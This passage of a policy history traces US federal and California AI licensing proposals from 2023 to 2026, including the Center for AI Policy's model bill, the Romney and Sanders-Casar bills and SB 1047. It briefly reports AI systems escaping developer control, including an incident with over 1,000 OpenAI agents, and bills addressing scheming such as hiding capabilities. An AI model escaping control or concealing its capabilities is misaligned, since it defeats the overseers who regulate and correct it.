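The most detailed public reading of the bill was *RTFB* (2024) by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and favors regulating frontier models. *RTFB* goes through the bill section by section, which makes it possible to compare the bill with the choices that Anderljung and colleagues had left open in July 2023.

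| Decision | Answer in the 2024 bill |
|---|---|
| Definition | Tiers of concern, with low concern initially meaning less than 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Agency | A new Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, whose head the president appoints and the Senate confirms |
| Timing | Permission before training and again before deployment, with further permits for hardware and for holding model weights |
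| License | Three randomly selected officials score the application against published criteria, normally within 60 days |
| Penalty | Prison, including terms of 10 to 25 years for knowing and serious violations |
| Appeal | A standing appeals board, then the courts |

The bill would have created a new agency, which could move quickly and build its own culture but would have to hire experts and set up enforcement from nothing. Mowshowitz showed the bill to an acquaintance who worked behind the scenes on other political causes. The acquaintance called it professionally drafted and "a very good v1", but considered the new agency its biggest mistake because an existing one already had staff and procedures. The group also had to settle smaller questions that a white paper can skip, such as who could work at the agency. The bill barred senior officials from owning AI stocks or having worked at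 a frontier laboratory in the previous three years. This guards against favoritism but also excludes many of the people who know the technology best. To help with recruitment, the bill let the agency pay up to 150% of normal salaries in many positions.

A developer of a low-concern system had no duties. A developer training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP had to register a training plan giving the model's purpose, the maximum computation and the location, and then test the model every month. If the model scored 80% on any listed benchmark, the developer had to stop training and report it, because the system now counted as high-concern. The plan also had to include the model's final benchmark scores, which puzzled Mowshowitz because nobody has those scores before training starts.

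High-concern systems were those with at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or with capabilities at or very near the frontier. They needed four kinds of permit: for building a computing cluster, training a model, storing its weights (the file of trained parameters) and releasing it. A company that did all four and released its model first to researchers and then to the public would probably need a fifth permit, because the public release would substantially change the set of users. It would also have to apply again if it made a major addition to the cluster or if the model had a feature that the training application hadn't mentioned. One clause exempted models that were already in use.

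The officials would score each application. For a training permit, they would consider the applicant's explanation of why the planned capabilities were safe, its theory of how those capabilities would develop, its plan to stop if the theory proved wrong, and its protections against the model escaping during training. For deployment, the criteria included evidence that the model was "robustly aligned" (would reliably do what its designers intended), the developer's ability to trace the model and shut it down, and the danger that the model could replicate itself or help someone make a biological weapon.

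The bill didn't say what score an applicant needed for a permit. Mowshowitz liked the criteria but would have turned more of them into fixed requirements, because a company might spend a fortune on a model without knowing what would earn it a permit. Officials could also consider an applicant's reputation, which might shut out newcomers or anyone the administration disliked. Yet he didn't think fixed rules alone would work, since a determined laboratory could satisfy their wording and defeat their purpose. The group left the new agency to decide how strict permits would be. The bill also gave the agency 12 months from passage to define a still higher tier, "extremely high-concern", and 30 months to set the rules for deploying such systems.

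Open models fitted badly into this system. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't trace every copy, switch the model off or stop users from training its safeguards away. Mowshowitz thought such a model was bound to fail five of the eight deployment considerations. The bill nevertheless required officials to weigh the benefits of open development fairly and to make no automatic decisions. He thought this avoided the issue, because no high-concern model with open weights could pass any reasonable version of the test. If he was right, the bill would in practice have stopped Meta and others from openly releasing frontier models, and it would have been more honest for the bill to say so.

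The bill's fast track was meant to exempt harmless systems from its other requirements through a form of less than two pages. It covered uses such as self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection, search engines and image generators. Mowshowitz would have based eligibility on a system's capabilities rather than its intended use. The list of uses and the limit on the form's length also turned Larsen's 2023 promise into terms a lawyer could check.

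The emergency section let the president declare an AI emergency for up to a year, which only Congress could extend. During an emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or order a general moratorium. The section put the "stop button" from the previous August into legislative language. The bill also included a broad liability clause.

### The constitutional objection and other attacks

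Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a rule that requires government permission before someone speaks or publishes, and American courts are more hostile to it than to punishment afterwards. Mowshowitz dismissed the charge, saying that such critics find everything unconstitutional, but he did not address the legal point. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that export licenses for encryption source code were a prior restraint on speech, although the full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Requiring a permit to publish model weights could be challenged on the same grounds. Requiring one to operate a large computing cluster looks much more like ordinary regulation of equipment, so the hardware rules might have survived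 even a successful challenge.

In case judges struck down part of the bill, the group included a severability clause asking them to rewrite any unconstitutional provision so that it reduced security risks as far as the Constitution allowed. The policy analyst Matt Mittelsteadt thought this came close to declaring AI too frightening for the Constitution to apply. Mowshowitz disliked the clause at first but then decided it was good law, though he wasn't sure Congress could give courts that job.

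Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another opponent of heavy regulation, attacked the bill more specifically. He called it the most authoritarian technology legislation he had seen in his career and quoted section 6, on the agency's power to make rules. Mowshowitz had skipped that section on his first reading and relied on a summary by Google's Gemini model that described the section as having a "balance of power". After reading the section, he agreed with part of Chilson's complaint.

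A disputed provision of the bill concerned the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel an agency's rule and forbids the agency to reissue it in substantially the same form. Under the bill, a new version that changed one material threshold or penalty by at least 20% would not count as substantially the same. If Congress canceled a rule with a $1 million fine, the agency could reissue it with a $1.2 million fine. Mowshowitz called this "shenanigans" and wanted the provision removed. The bill also let the agency's administrator put urgent rules into effect before the normal waiting period ended, a decision that existing law reserves for the president.

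Chilson repeated his criticism in an article for the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Green-Lowe replied in a letter to the editor that the bill explicitly exempted harmless systems such as weather models, that open-source projects would pay no application fees and receive fair treatment, and that emergency powers would lapse without presidential approval after two months, not the six Chilson had given. The first point overstates the exemption if developers of large weather models still had to submit the fast-track form. The second doesn't address Chilson's complaint that open-source projects would have to track their users, since developers may be unable to tell who has downloaded their models. The two-month limit is compatible with the one-year limit Mowshowitz described, because the two-month limit applied before the president acted and the one-year limit applied afterwards.

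Critics who read the published text in April 2024 also found other problems, including mistakes of the kind that congressional attorneys catch. One clause protected emergency powers "granted by Section 11", but section 11 dealt with appeals and the emergency powers were in section 16. Mowshowitz also noticed confused numbering in the permit section. Jules Robins, the only person who answered his public request for other readers, found two substantive gaps. Developers might learn to train a frontier model on scattered computers, without the large stock of specialized chips that the agency would be watching. And a powerful model built for a narrow purpose, such as predicting supply and demand, might pick up broad abilities that its tier didn't reflect.

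### Keeping a bill ready for the next crisis

In August 2023 the group wanted to pass a law while the window was open. By 2025 Green-Lowe, who had become executive director, described its main strategy as having the legislation ready, talking to people about it and preparing for a crisis. The group also urged Congress to pass the bill immediately, but he wasn't especially optimistic that it would. He thought an AI disaster might lead to safety legislation, as the September 11 attacks led to the PATRIOT Act and the 2008 crash led to the Dodd-Frank Act. Staff who already knew the proposal would then have a plan to use. He thought the movement had wasted the spring 2023 window because it had no concrete policy or network of advocates.

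This is close to Kingdon's advice, and it required the group to keep updating its text and stay in touch with its contacts for an unknown number of years. The Center for AI Policy (2025) released a second edition, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, on April 29 of that year. It exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training, ten times Larsen's October 2023 figure for the cost of a large training run. Private auditors would first examine a frontier system. A new Frontier AI Administration would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. Green-Lowe said the changes reduced the bill's reliance on bureaucracy to appeal to Republicans, who now controlled Congress and the White House.

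The $1 billion floor addressed the old complaint about hobbyists and academics. But as a commenter had pointed out in 2023, training gets cheaper every year, so a model of a given ability eventually costs less than any fixed sum. When another critic complained that the bill's technical definitions would go out of date, Green-Lowe quoted the passage on page 12 that let the administrator change them by regulation. Nobody in the group could cite a passage like that in August 2023, when readers asked who would write the safety standards.

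The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) called the bill "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress and something like the minimum needed to protect humanity. The group was willing to let offices split the bill up, compromise on it or use it without giving credit. It did not find a member of Congress to introduce either edition. By Green-Lowe's count, it held 406 congressional meetings, and three offices accepted its edits to their own AI bills, none of which passed. Some of the edits strengthened a safety office or protected its officials' financial independence.

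Shortly after releasing the new edition, the group ran out of money. In May 2025 it had about $150,000 in reserve and was spending $133,000 a month on a staff of ten, and the foundations and donors it had counted on turned it down. It closed that year, after about two years of work. Green-Lowe blamed funders for relying too heavily on Larsen's loss of interest, which he said was mostly for private reasons. A former colleague put more weight on the group's own mistakes, especially hiring too quickly and disagreeing about direction. Funders told Green-Lowe that other organizations were a better use of the money, but none told him that the policy proposals were unrealistic. One of the staff's last tasks was to compile internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a successor.

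## Licensing in Congress: a framework in 2023, bill text later

On September 8, 2023, while the Center for AI Policy was still drafting its bill, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the May hearing where Altman testified, announced a framework that began with a licensing system. Blumenthal told a Connecticut news site that he hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by the end of the year, according to *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, an Inside Privacy post by lawyers at Covington.

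The framework has five parts, which come to about 500 words in the copy held by an online archive of AI policy documents, AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023):

1. Companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)", or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body, which could audit companies seeking licenses.
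2. The oversight body and private citizens could take AI companies to court over harm. (The senators had already put one piece of this into a bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act.)
3. Export controls and sanctions would keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries.
4. Developers would disclose essential facts about a model's training data, limitations and safety, and AI providers would watermark deepfakes.
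5. Companies using AI for important decisions would have to tell the people affected, who could ask for a human review. Generative AI involving children would face strict limits.

The first sentence of the licensing part would have been hard to turn into a bill. The heading refers to a license, but the sentence requires companies to register, which usually means only giving the government information. It names GPT-4 as an example of a "sophisticated" model but gives no amount of computation, test score or cost for deciding whether the next model would count. The senators wanted a new oversight body but didn't say who would appoint its members or what it would cost. They said only that they would consider letting state attorneys general share the enforcement.

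The standards were also incomplete. To get a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. A company could meet those conditions even if it discovered that its model was dangerous. The framework doesn't specify whether the oversight body would then have to refuse the license, and it sets no penalty for a company that goes ahead without one.

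### Praise and advice for the senators

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the framework "a strong and positive step". The endorsement committed Microsoft to little, since nobody could yet tell which of its models would need a license. Smith's remark appears in the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (October 24, 2023), the most detailed of the three responses discussed here.

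The center argued that any bill based on the framework had to include specific criteria for which systems need a license. It proposed a set of thresholds, and a system that crossed any one of them would need a license. The oversight body would adjust the thresholds as algorithms improved. Officials reviewing an application would consider the developer's technical safeguards, its security against leaks and theft, and its tests of whether the system could do things such as design bioweapons or copy itself without human help. The center also recommended strict liability for developers whose models caused more than $100 million in tangible damage.

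A legislative attorney could have used much of this, and several of the ideas reappeared in the center's model bill the next spring. But the response was a list of recommendations with no operative wording. It ended with a call for Congress to pass the framework into law, although the framework contained no legislative text to enact.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted news reports that a bill would follow. It said lawmakers would need to define safety, responsibility and harm before they could license anyone, and offered its work on a database of AI incidents as a starting point for cataloging harms. It also promised more research in the coming months, which would have helped others write the definitions, but it did not write them itself.

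None of the three published statutory text for the framework, and there is no public evidence that anyone else outside Congress supplied it. Someone may have helped privately, since congressional offices seldom disclose who sent them wording.

### What Congress had in statutory text

Congress produced many AI bills in 2023, most of which called for labels, studies or task forces. Anna Lenhart, a policy fellow at George Washington University, described the new bills as a "scattered approach" in her public inventory of them, *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)* (Lenhart, 2023). She last updated the inventory on the day the Center for AI Policy published its response.

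Some of the labeling bills were thorough. The AI Labeling Act, from Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy, would have required developers to mark AI-generated content, record in the file which tool had made it and when, and cut off customers who removed the marks. Representative Ritchie Torres's bill prescribed the exact wording of a one-sentence disclaimer but did not define generative AI. Two Senate bills on AI and biological threats would have required health officials to assess and plan for the risk, but placed no requirements on developers. Among the bills in the inventory, the National AI Commission Act came closest to oversight of frontier models. It would have set up a commission to consider, among other things, whether an oversight structure for powerful general-purpose systems was feasible.

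Lenhart also listed the Blumenthal-Hawley framework alongside actual bills in a section on new agencies and licensing. The senators had promised researchers access to data in general terms, and Lenhart said she was "really excited to see that text." One of the bills in that section included a licensing office. The table lists it with two bills introduced after Lenhart's last update.

| Bill | Introduced | Whom it covered | What it required |
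|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2597 (Warren and Graham) | July 2023 | Operators of dominant online platforms | A license to operate, and a yearly certification of compliance by executives |
| S. 3312 (Thune and seven others) | November 2023 | Mainly organizations that use AI for sensitive decisions | Reports to the Commerce Department, with risk assessments and certification for the most sensitive uses |
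| H.R. 6881 (Beyer and Eshoo) | December 2023 | Providers of widely used foundation models | Disclosure about training data and how the model works |

None of the three would have required a license for frontier models as such. Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham's bill, the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, would have licensed companies based on the size of their platforms, whether or not they trained models. A young company with the world's most capable model but no dominant platform would not have needed a license. Still, a drafter working for Blumenthal and Hawley could have borrowed parts of the bill, including the licensing office, the annual certification and the power to revoke licenses.

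S. 3312, the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*, classified AI systems by use. "High-impact" systems were those built to make decisions about housing, jobs, credit, education, health care or insurance. "Critical-impact" systems included those used in criminal justice, in biometric identification and to run critical infrastructure. In both cases the use also had to pose a significant risk to constitutional rights or safety, and the bill defined significant risk as a combination of severe, high-intensity, high-probability and long-lasting risk. Read literally, that definition excludes an unlikely disaster that would kill millions, the kind of risk that most concerned the safety organizations. The Senate Commerce Committee reported a rewritten version in December 2024, but it did not become law.

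H.R. 6881, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, was closest to the framework in coverage because it applied to general-purpose models regardless of use. But it relied on disclosure under Federal Trade Commission rules and did not require developers to get permission for anything.

### Three later bills

The first Senate bill text aimed specifically at frontier models came from a different group of senators. In September 2023, the month of the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats heard testimony that advanced models could help people create extreme dangers to national security, and that the government might lack the authority to respond. Mitt Romney and three colleagues published their own framework in April 2024. On December 19, Romney introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, with Jack Reed, Jerry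 Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan as cosponsors. The bill's findings cite the 2023 hearing.

Romney's bill settled most of what Blumenthal and Hawley had left open:

| Decision | Blumenthal-Hawley framework, 2023 | Romney bill, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Sophisticated" models such as GPT-4 | General-purpose models, or models for fields such as biology and cybersecurity, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
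| Agency | An independent oversight body | An AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, with $50 million |
| Timing | Testing before deployment | Evaluation before deployment, then up to 90 days for an official review |
| Standard | Four programs that a developer must maintain | Enough protection against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks |
| Penalty | None stated | Up to 10 years in prison for knowingly deploying a prohibited model, and fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the rules |
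| Appeal | None stated | A second review by the office, or an appeal to the Secretary of Commerce |

The bill also required owners of large data centers to report them, and required chip sellers and cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers. Owners had to report a data center if it could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, it would reach the covered-model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, so the two thresholds are reasonably consistent.

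This came close to licensing. A developer had to evaluate its model and notify the office, which could then review the model and prohibit its release. But the bill outlawed deploying a model only if the office had already prohibited it. It did not explicitly require developers to wait for approval, although later regulations could have set a timetable. The office could act only on the five listed kinds of risk, and the bill barred it from requiring tests for any others. The office could have acted on a model that might escape human control only if the model also posed one of those five risks.

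Blumenthal and Hawley had named GPT-4 as a model to license. It used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP or so, only about a fifth of the computation needed for Romney's bill to cover a model.

A more basic flaw was that the definition covered only models "accessible to users in the United States". A company could have argued that nobody could use an unreleased model yet, so the bill didn't apply until after the release that officials were supposed to review. A court might well have rejected that reading as absurd, but changing a few words would have prevented the argument. The appeals provision also refers to a "clause (i)" that doesn't exist. An identifier in the published file suggests that the Senate's own drafting attorneys wrote the bill, so outsiders were not the only ones who made mistakes like those in the Center for AI Policy's model bill.

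Bills don't list outside contributors, and there is no record of anyone outside the Senate writing part of this one. The bill went to the Commerce Committee and expired about two weeks later, when that Congress ended and Romney left office.

Blumenthal and Hawley introduced their own bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), in September 2025. It would require the Department of Energy to start a testing program within 90 days of passage, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to LegisTrack, another bill-tracking site. The fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day, which was the maximum in Romney's bill.

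S. 2938 covers more of what safety organizations worry about. Its list of adverse incidents includes loss of control and "scheming behavior", such as an AI system hiding its true capabilities. Under the bill's program, officials would test models, in part by attacking their safeguards, and give developers formal reports on the risks they found. According to Congress Docket, the program would also produce proposals for future regulation. The senators had therefore moved from proposing a licensing system to proposing a program that would gather evidence and suggest what oversight Congress might create next. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

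No event clearly prompted S. 2938, and no outside drafter has come forward. A year later, Congress had still done little to regulate the industry, according to *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026).

The trigger for the third bill is much clearer. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced "forthcoming legislation" in a release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The release cited recent incidents in which AI systems had escaped their developers' control, including one in July involving more than 1,000 OpenAI agents. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill's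 text on September 23, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, now S. 5493 in the Senate, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a threshold GPT-4 would exceed, would stop until the department had staff and rules. After that, any company building or selling such a system would need a charter from the department (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Companies would also submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The charter is effectively a license, which makes this the only federal bill discussed here that would require permission to build frontier models.

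The permanent ban was harder to define. Sanders and Casar's press summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* included systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. News accounts of the text describe systems that exceed it. If the sponsors did drop "match," that part of the ban no longer covers systems that only equal human performance.

The bill also prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, pointed out that the sponsors' press release credits current models with automating research to build smarter AI. By that description, the bill would outlaw models already in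 use, whatever the charter rules said. Reason opposes this kind of regulation, but its objection rests on the sponsors' words and is hard to answer. The best reply is that the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might be able to bring a model back within the law.

Casar has since proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI) as a priority for the next Congress. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill. According to Reason, that bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

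Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but preferred a more measured approach. These responses do not show who drafted the bill. It was still pending in early December 2026 and will expire in January unless Congress passes it first.

### The gap between framework and text

| Senators and representatives | First public outline | Statutory text | Gap |
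|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley | September 2023 | September 2025 | About 24 months |
| Romney and colleagues | April 2024 | December 2024 | About 8 months |
| Sanders and Casar | September 3, 2026 | September 23, 2026 | 20 days |

Blumenthal and Hawley introduced their bill about 21 months after their own target of the end of 2023, and it left out the license. Neither appears to have explained the delay publicly.

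A general shortage of people who could write such a bill probably didn't cause the delay. Warren and Graham had statutory text for a licensing office before the framework appeared, and Thune's group introduced its long and technical bill ten weeks afterward. The lack of an outside draft better explains the first six months, when no safety organization had published a federal licensing bill. From March 2024, the senators behind the framework could have adapted the Center for AI Policy's text, but they took another 18 months to produce a bill and chose a different design.

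Unsettled policy is at least as plausible a cause of the delay. Between the framework and the bill, Blumenthal and Hawley replaced an independent body with the Department of Energy and a license with compulsory testing. An attorney could not have written the final text until they had made those choices. Romney's April framework likewise listed several options for who would handle oversight, from existing departments to a new agency, and the December bill placed it in Commerce. The 20 days that Sanders and Casar took do not prove that drafting is quick once the sponsors know what they want, because their staff could have been writing for months before the announcement.

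## California: an outline in September 2023, a full bill in February 2024

California state senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, published SB 294, the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 13, 2023, five days after Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework. It was an outline nearly as short as theirs. Less than five months later, he introduced a full bill, SB 1047, which safety organizations had helped write. SB 1047 came out two months before the Center for AI Policy formally announced its model bill.

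Wiener had been hearing about AI risk from people around San Francisco. He went to a series of "A.I. salons" there in 2023, according to a New York Times report quoted by Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill. The blogger adds that someone asked the blogger's former girlfriend to explain the risk to a state senator, and she worked out her pitch on the drive to Wiener's office. In *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI* (2024), Wiener told Albergotti that he and his staff had spent nearly a year meeting people with all sorts of views. The meetings therefore began in about the spring of 2023, when Wasil was visiting congressional offices.

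Dean Ball, a policy analyst and prominent critic of the bill, pointed out in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, had previously paid for housing advocacy that Wiener championed. That may explain how some of the people involved knew each other, but it is weak evidence of who shaped the bill.

SB 294 would have required developers of frontier models to tell the state what risks they tested for, how they planned to improve the tests, and what they would do if they saw warning signs. A reviewing body would assess these plans and carry out audits. Companies that failed to take appropriate precautions would be liable for the resulting harm. Cloud companies would have to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a frontier model, and the state would build CalCompute, a public computing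 cluster for researchers and small developers. This summary comes from a release by Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*.

The bill ran to less than three pages and left most drafting questions open. It would have used computing power to determine which models it covered, but it set no threshold, and Akin's *California Senate Bill 294* (2023) noted that it didn't define "frontier" models. Wiener told TIME that lawmakers had yet to decide whether companies or individual employees would be liable, and that no existing agency could implement the law "tomorrow".

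### Why Wiener started with an intent bill

The legislative calendar was one reason for starting with an outline. According to BABL AI's *California Bill Calls for AI Regulation and Proposed Research Cloud*, California's session ended on September 14, the day after the announcement, and lawmakers would not return until January 3. No bill introduced that late could have passed in 2023. An intent bill gave the proposal a number and let people comment on it over the autumn. Wiener said the best way to get feedback was to "put legislative text in print", and he planned to have the full version ready in January.

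Wiener's text was so short because he didn't have a complete bill. The calendar wasn't the reason, since he could have printed a complete bill for comment just as easily. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that Wiener put out the intent bill and then looked for organizations to help turn it into "full, detailed legislation".

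Safety researchers had already contributed ideas. According to the release, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, was consulted on the bill. Christiano said in the release that laboratories should have clear policies for spotting early signs of dangerous capabilities and reacting to them, which is close to what SB 294 proposed to require. So in September 2023 the field could offer a willing legislator a workable regulatory idea, but apparently no draft legislation.

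### Who wrote the full bill

Three organizations sponsored the bill, which in California means they were outside groups that backed it. *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark* (He, 2024) describes how they divided the work. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy affiliate of the nonprofit that published the extinction statement in May 2023, had the most input in drafting the regulations. Economic Security California, a progressive group, worked mostly on CalCompute. Encode Justice, a youth organization, handled advocacy and lobbying.

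Wiener's interest helped lead to the creation of the Action Fund, which did much of the drafting. Calvin said the Center set up the Fund after inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener, because it wanted to do more direct policy work.

The origin of CalCompute is less clear. It was already in SB 294, which by Calvin's account came before Wiener looked for drafting partners, and according to the September release, it built on a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud. Astral Codex Ten, however, credits the idea to Economic Security California's parent project and supposes that someone made a deal to combine that project's wish list with the safety groups'. Economic Security California may have been talking to Wiener before SB 294, or it may have developed an idea that his office already had.

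Some of SB 1047's text could not have been written in September because it drew on Biden's executive order, which came out on October 30, in the middle of the drafting. Calvin said the bill was meant to pick up where the order left off. SB 1047 adopted the order's three categories of danger: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and AI systems that evade human control. It also used the order's figure of 10²⁶ operations for the threshold that SB 294 had left blank.

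Critics often attribute the bill to Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. Ball wrote that Hendrycks and the Center had drafted it "in all but name". *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA’s AI Bill* (Gorrell, 2024) makes the narrower claim that the Center's lobbying arm "helped draft" it, which agrees with He's reporting and Calvin's own account. The encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* says Wiener authored the bill, but in California that means only that he introduced it.

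The participants give Wiener a larger role than Ball does. Calvin contrasted him with legislators who defer to staff and outside groups, and said Wiener was "very deeply in the details". Wiener wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) that "my team and I" had designed the framework. Both men had reason to stress Wiener's role while opponents were calling the bill the work of a pressure group. Still, Wiener's letter lists three proposals he rejected: a license before release, automatic liability for damage, and a right for any member of the public to sue. If the sponsors had decided alone, they might well have kept one of these. The best-supported version is that the Action Fund did most of the outside drafting within limits Wiener set. None of these first-hand accounts identifies Hendrycks as the drafter.

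Hendrycks's position caused trouble for the bill because he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company selling AI safety compliance tools. Gorrell argued that the company stood to gain from the audits the bill would require. Hendrycks then announced that he would divest.

Even if the Center for AI Policy had finished its licensing bill in September 2023, Wiener would have had to remove the bill's central provision before using it, because he rejected licensing.

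### The text introduced on February 7

SB 1047 applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or likely to perform as well as such models on common benchmarks. No model was believed to have been trained with that many operations yet. The bill addressed "hazardous capabilities", which would make certain disasters much easier to cause. These disasters included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model committing crimes on its own.

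A developer's duties depended on a "positive safety determination". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the version of March 20, sets out the procedure:

1. Before training, the developer decided whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety and for later modifications by others. If so, it certified this to the state under penalty of perjury.
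2. A developer that couldn't do this had to secure the model against theft, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and follow a written safety protocol. It could not begin training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
3. After training, it tested the model and could make the determination then.
4. If the model still failed, the developer had to add safeguards before release, and could not release it at all while the risk remained unreasonable.

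The first step required a prediction about a model that didn't exist yet. Anderljung and colleagues had cited unexpected capabilities as a reason to regulate frontier models, so a careful executive would have hesitated to sign the certificate. The bill excused good-faith mistakes if the developer reported them within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. Even so, most developers of covered models would probably have taken the second route.

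A new Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology would review certificates, issue guidance, and accredit outside auditors. Developers would not need the division's permission to proceed, so the bill was not a licensing law, although a developer could violate it by going ahead with an unreasonably dangerous model. Only the attorney general could sue to enforce the bill. Penalties could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30% for later ones, and a court could order a model deleted if it had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The bill would also protect employees who reported violations.

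Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told He that the sponsors had discussed private lawsuits and rules on election interference, but left them out so that the bill would cover the worst harms "in a politically reasonable way". As He noted, targeting models nobody had built yet might also soften the opposition.

SB 1047 settled nearly all the questions that SB 294 had left open, but it had drafting errors. The Judiciary Committee found that the words "in 2024" remained in the definition of a covered model by accident. A developer could have argued that the definition covered only models trained that year. Wiener agreed to delete the words.

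### What changed after people could read it

Wiener expected complaints when he introduced the bill, but two weeks later he told Albergotti that nobody had yelled at him and that even some people who favored faster AI development didn't hate it. By May 20, eight months after he published the outline, he was writing an open letter to answer what he called a flurry of social media posts, and said he had been meeting many people from startups and the open-source community. The outline, SB 294, had drawn useful comments before he introduced the full bill, but open-source developers had little reason to object to it because they couldn't tell from it whether their own models would be covered.

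The bill changed most in June and August. The table compares the spring text with the version after the August 15 amendments. The source for the June changes is the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), and the source for the August changes is Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

| Subject | Spring 2024 | After August 15 |
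|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More than 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing |
| Modified models | Exempt if derived from an existing model | Covered if the modifier spends at least $10 million on computing |
| Legal standard | Reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities | Take reasonable care |
| State body | Frontier Model Division | Existing Government Operations Agency, overseen by a nine-member board |
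| False statements | Penalty of perjury | Existing law on false documents |
| Safety protocols | Sent to the state | Published, with redactions |
| Civil penalties | For violations generally | Only where a violation causes harm or an imminent threat |

The new $100 million cost test kept the bill from eventually covering small companies that matched an older frontier model with less computation, as the benchmark clause alone would have done. But like the Center for AI Policy's later $1 billion floor, the test would cover fewer models as computing got cheaper. A run of 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million in 2024, so if the price of computing halved, a developer could use about 2 × 10²⁶ operations before the law applied.

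The June amendments removed the exemption that had developed from the positive safety determination, so every covered developer needed a safety protocol. They also required outside audits from 2028. In August Wiener dropped the requirement that developers specify their tests before training, because testing often depends on the results of earlier tests. He also dropped a rule requiring uniform prices for access to models and computing, which startups and larger companies had criticized. These changes made the bill easier to comply with and only slightly weakened its protection against disasters.

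Other amendments weakened the bill. Under the August text, a developer that ignored its safety protocol would face civil penalties only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat, although the attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction. The amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division after Anthropic questioned whether California could run a new regulator well. Calvin thought the company had a fair point about money and technical talent, and said the state's budget deficit was another reason for the change. By late August, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, the bill's main effect was to make frontier companies develop and publish safety plans. The podcast's host called this version less ambitious but probably better.

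The concessions won over few opponents. Anthropic had been neutral and eventually supported the bill, Astral Codex Ten reported, but OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nancy Pelosi and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Calvin said the opposition had grown louder as the bill became milder. He thought many opponents cared less about the bill's details than about stopping any regulation of models before other states copied it.

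### The votes and the veto

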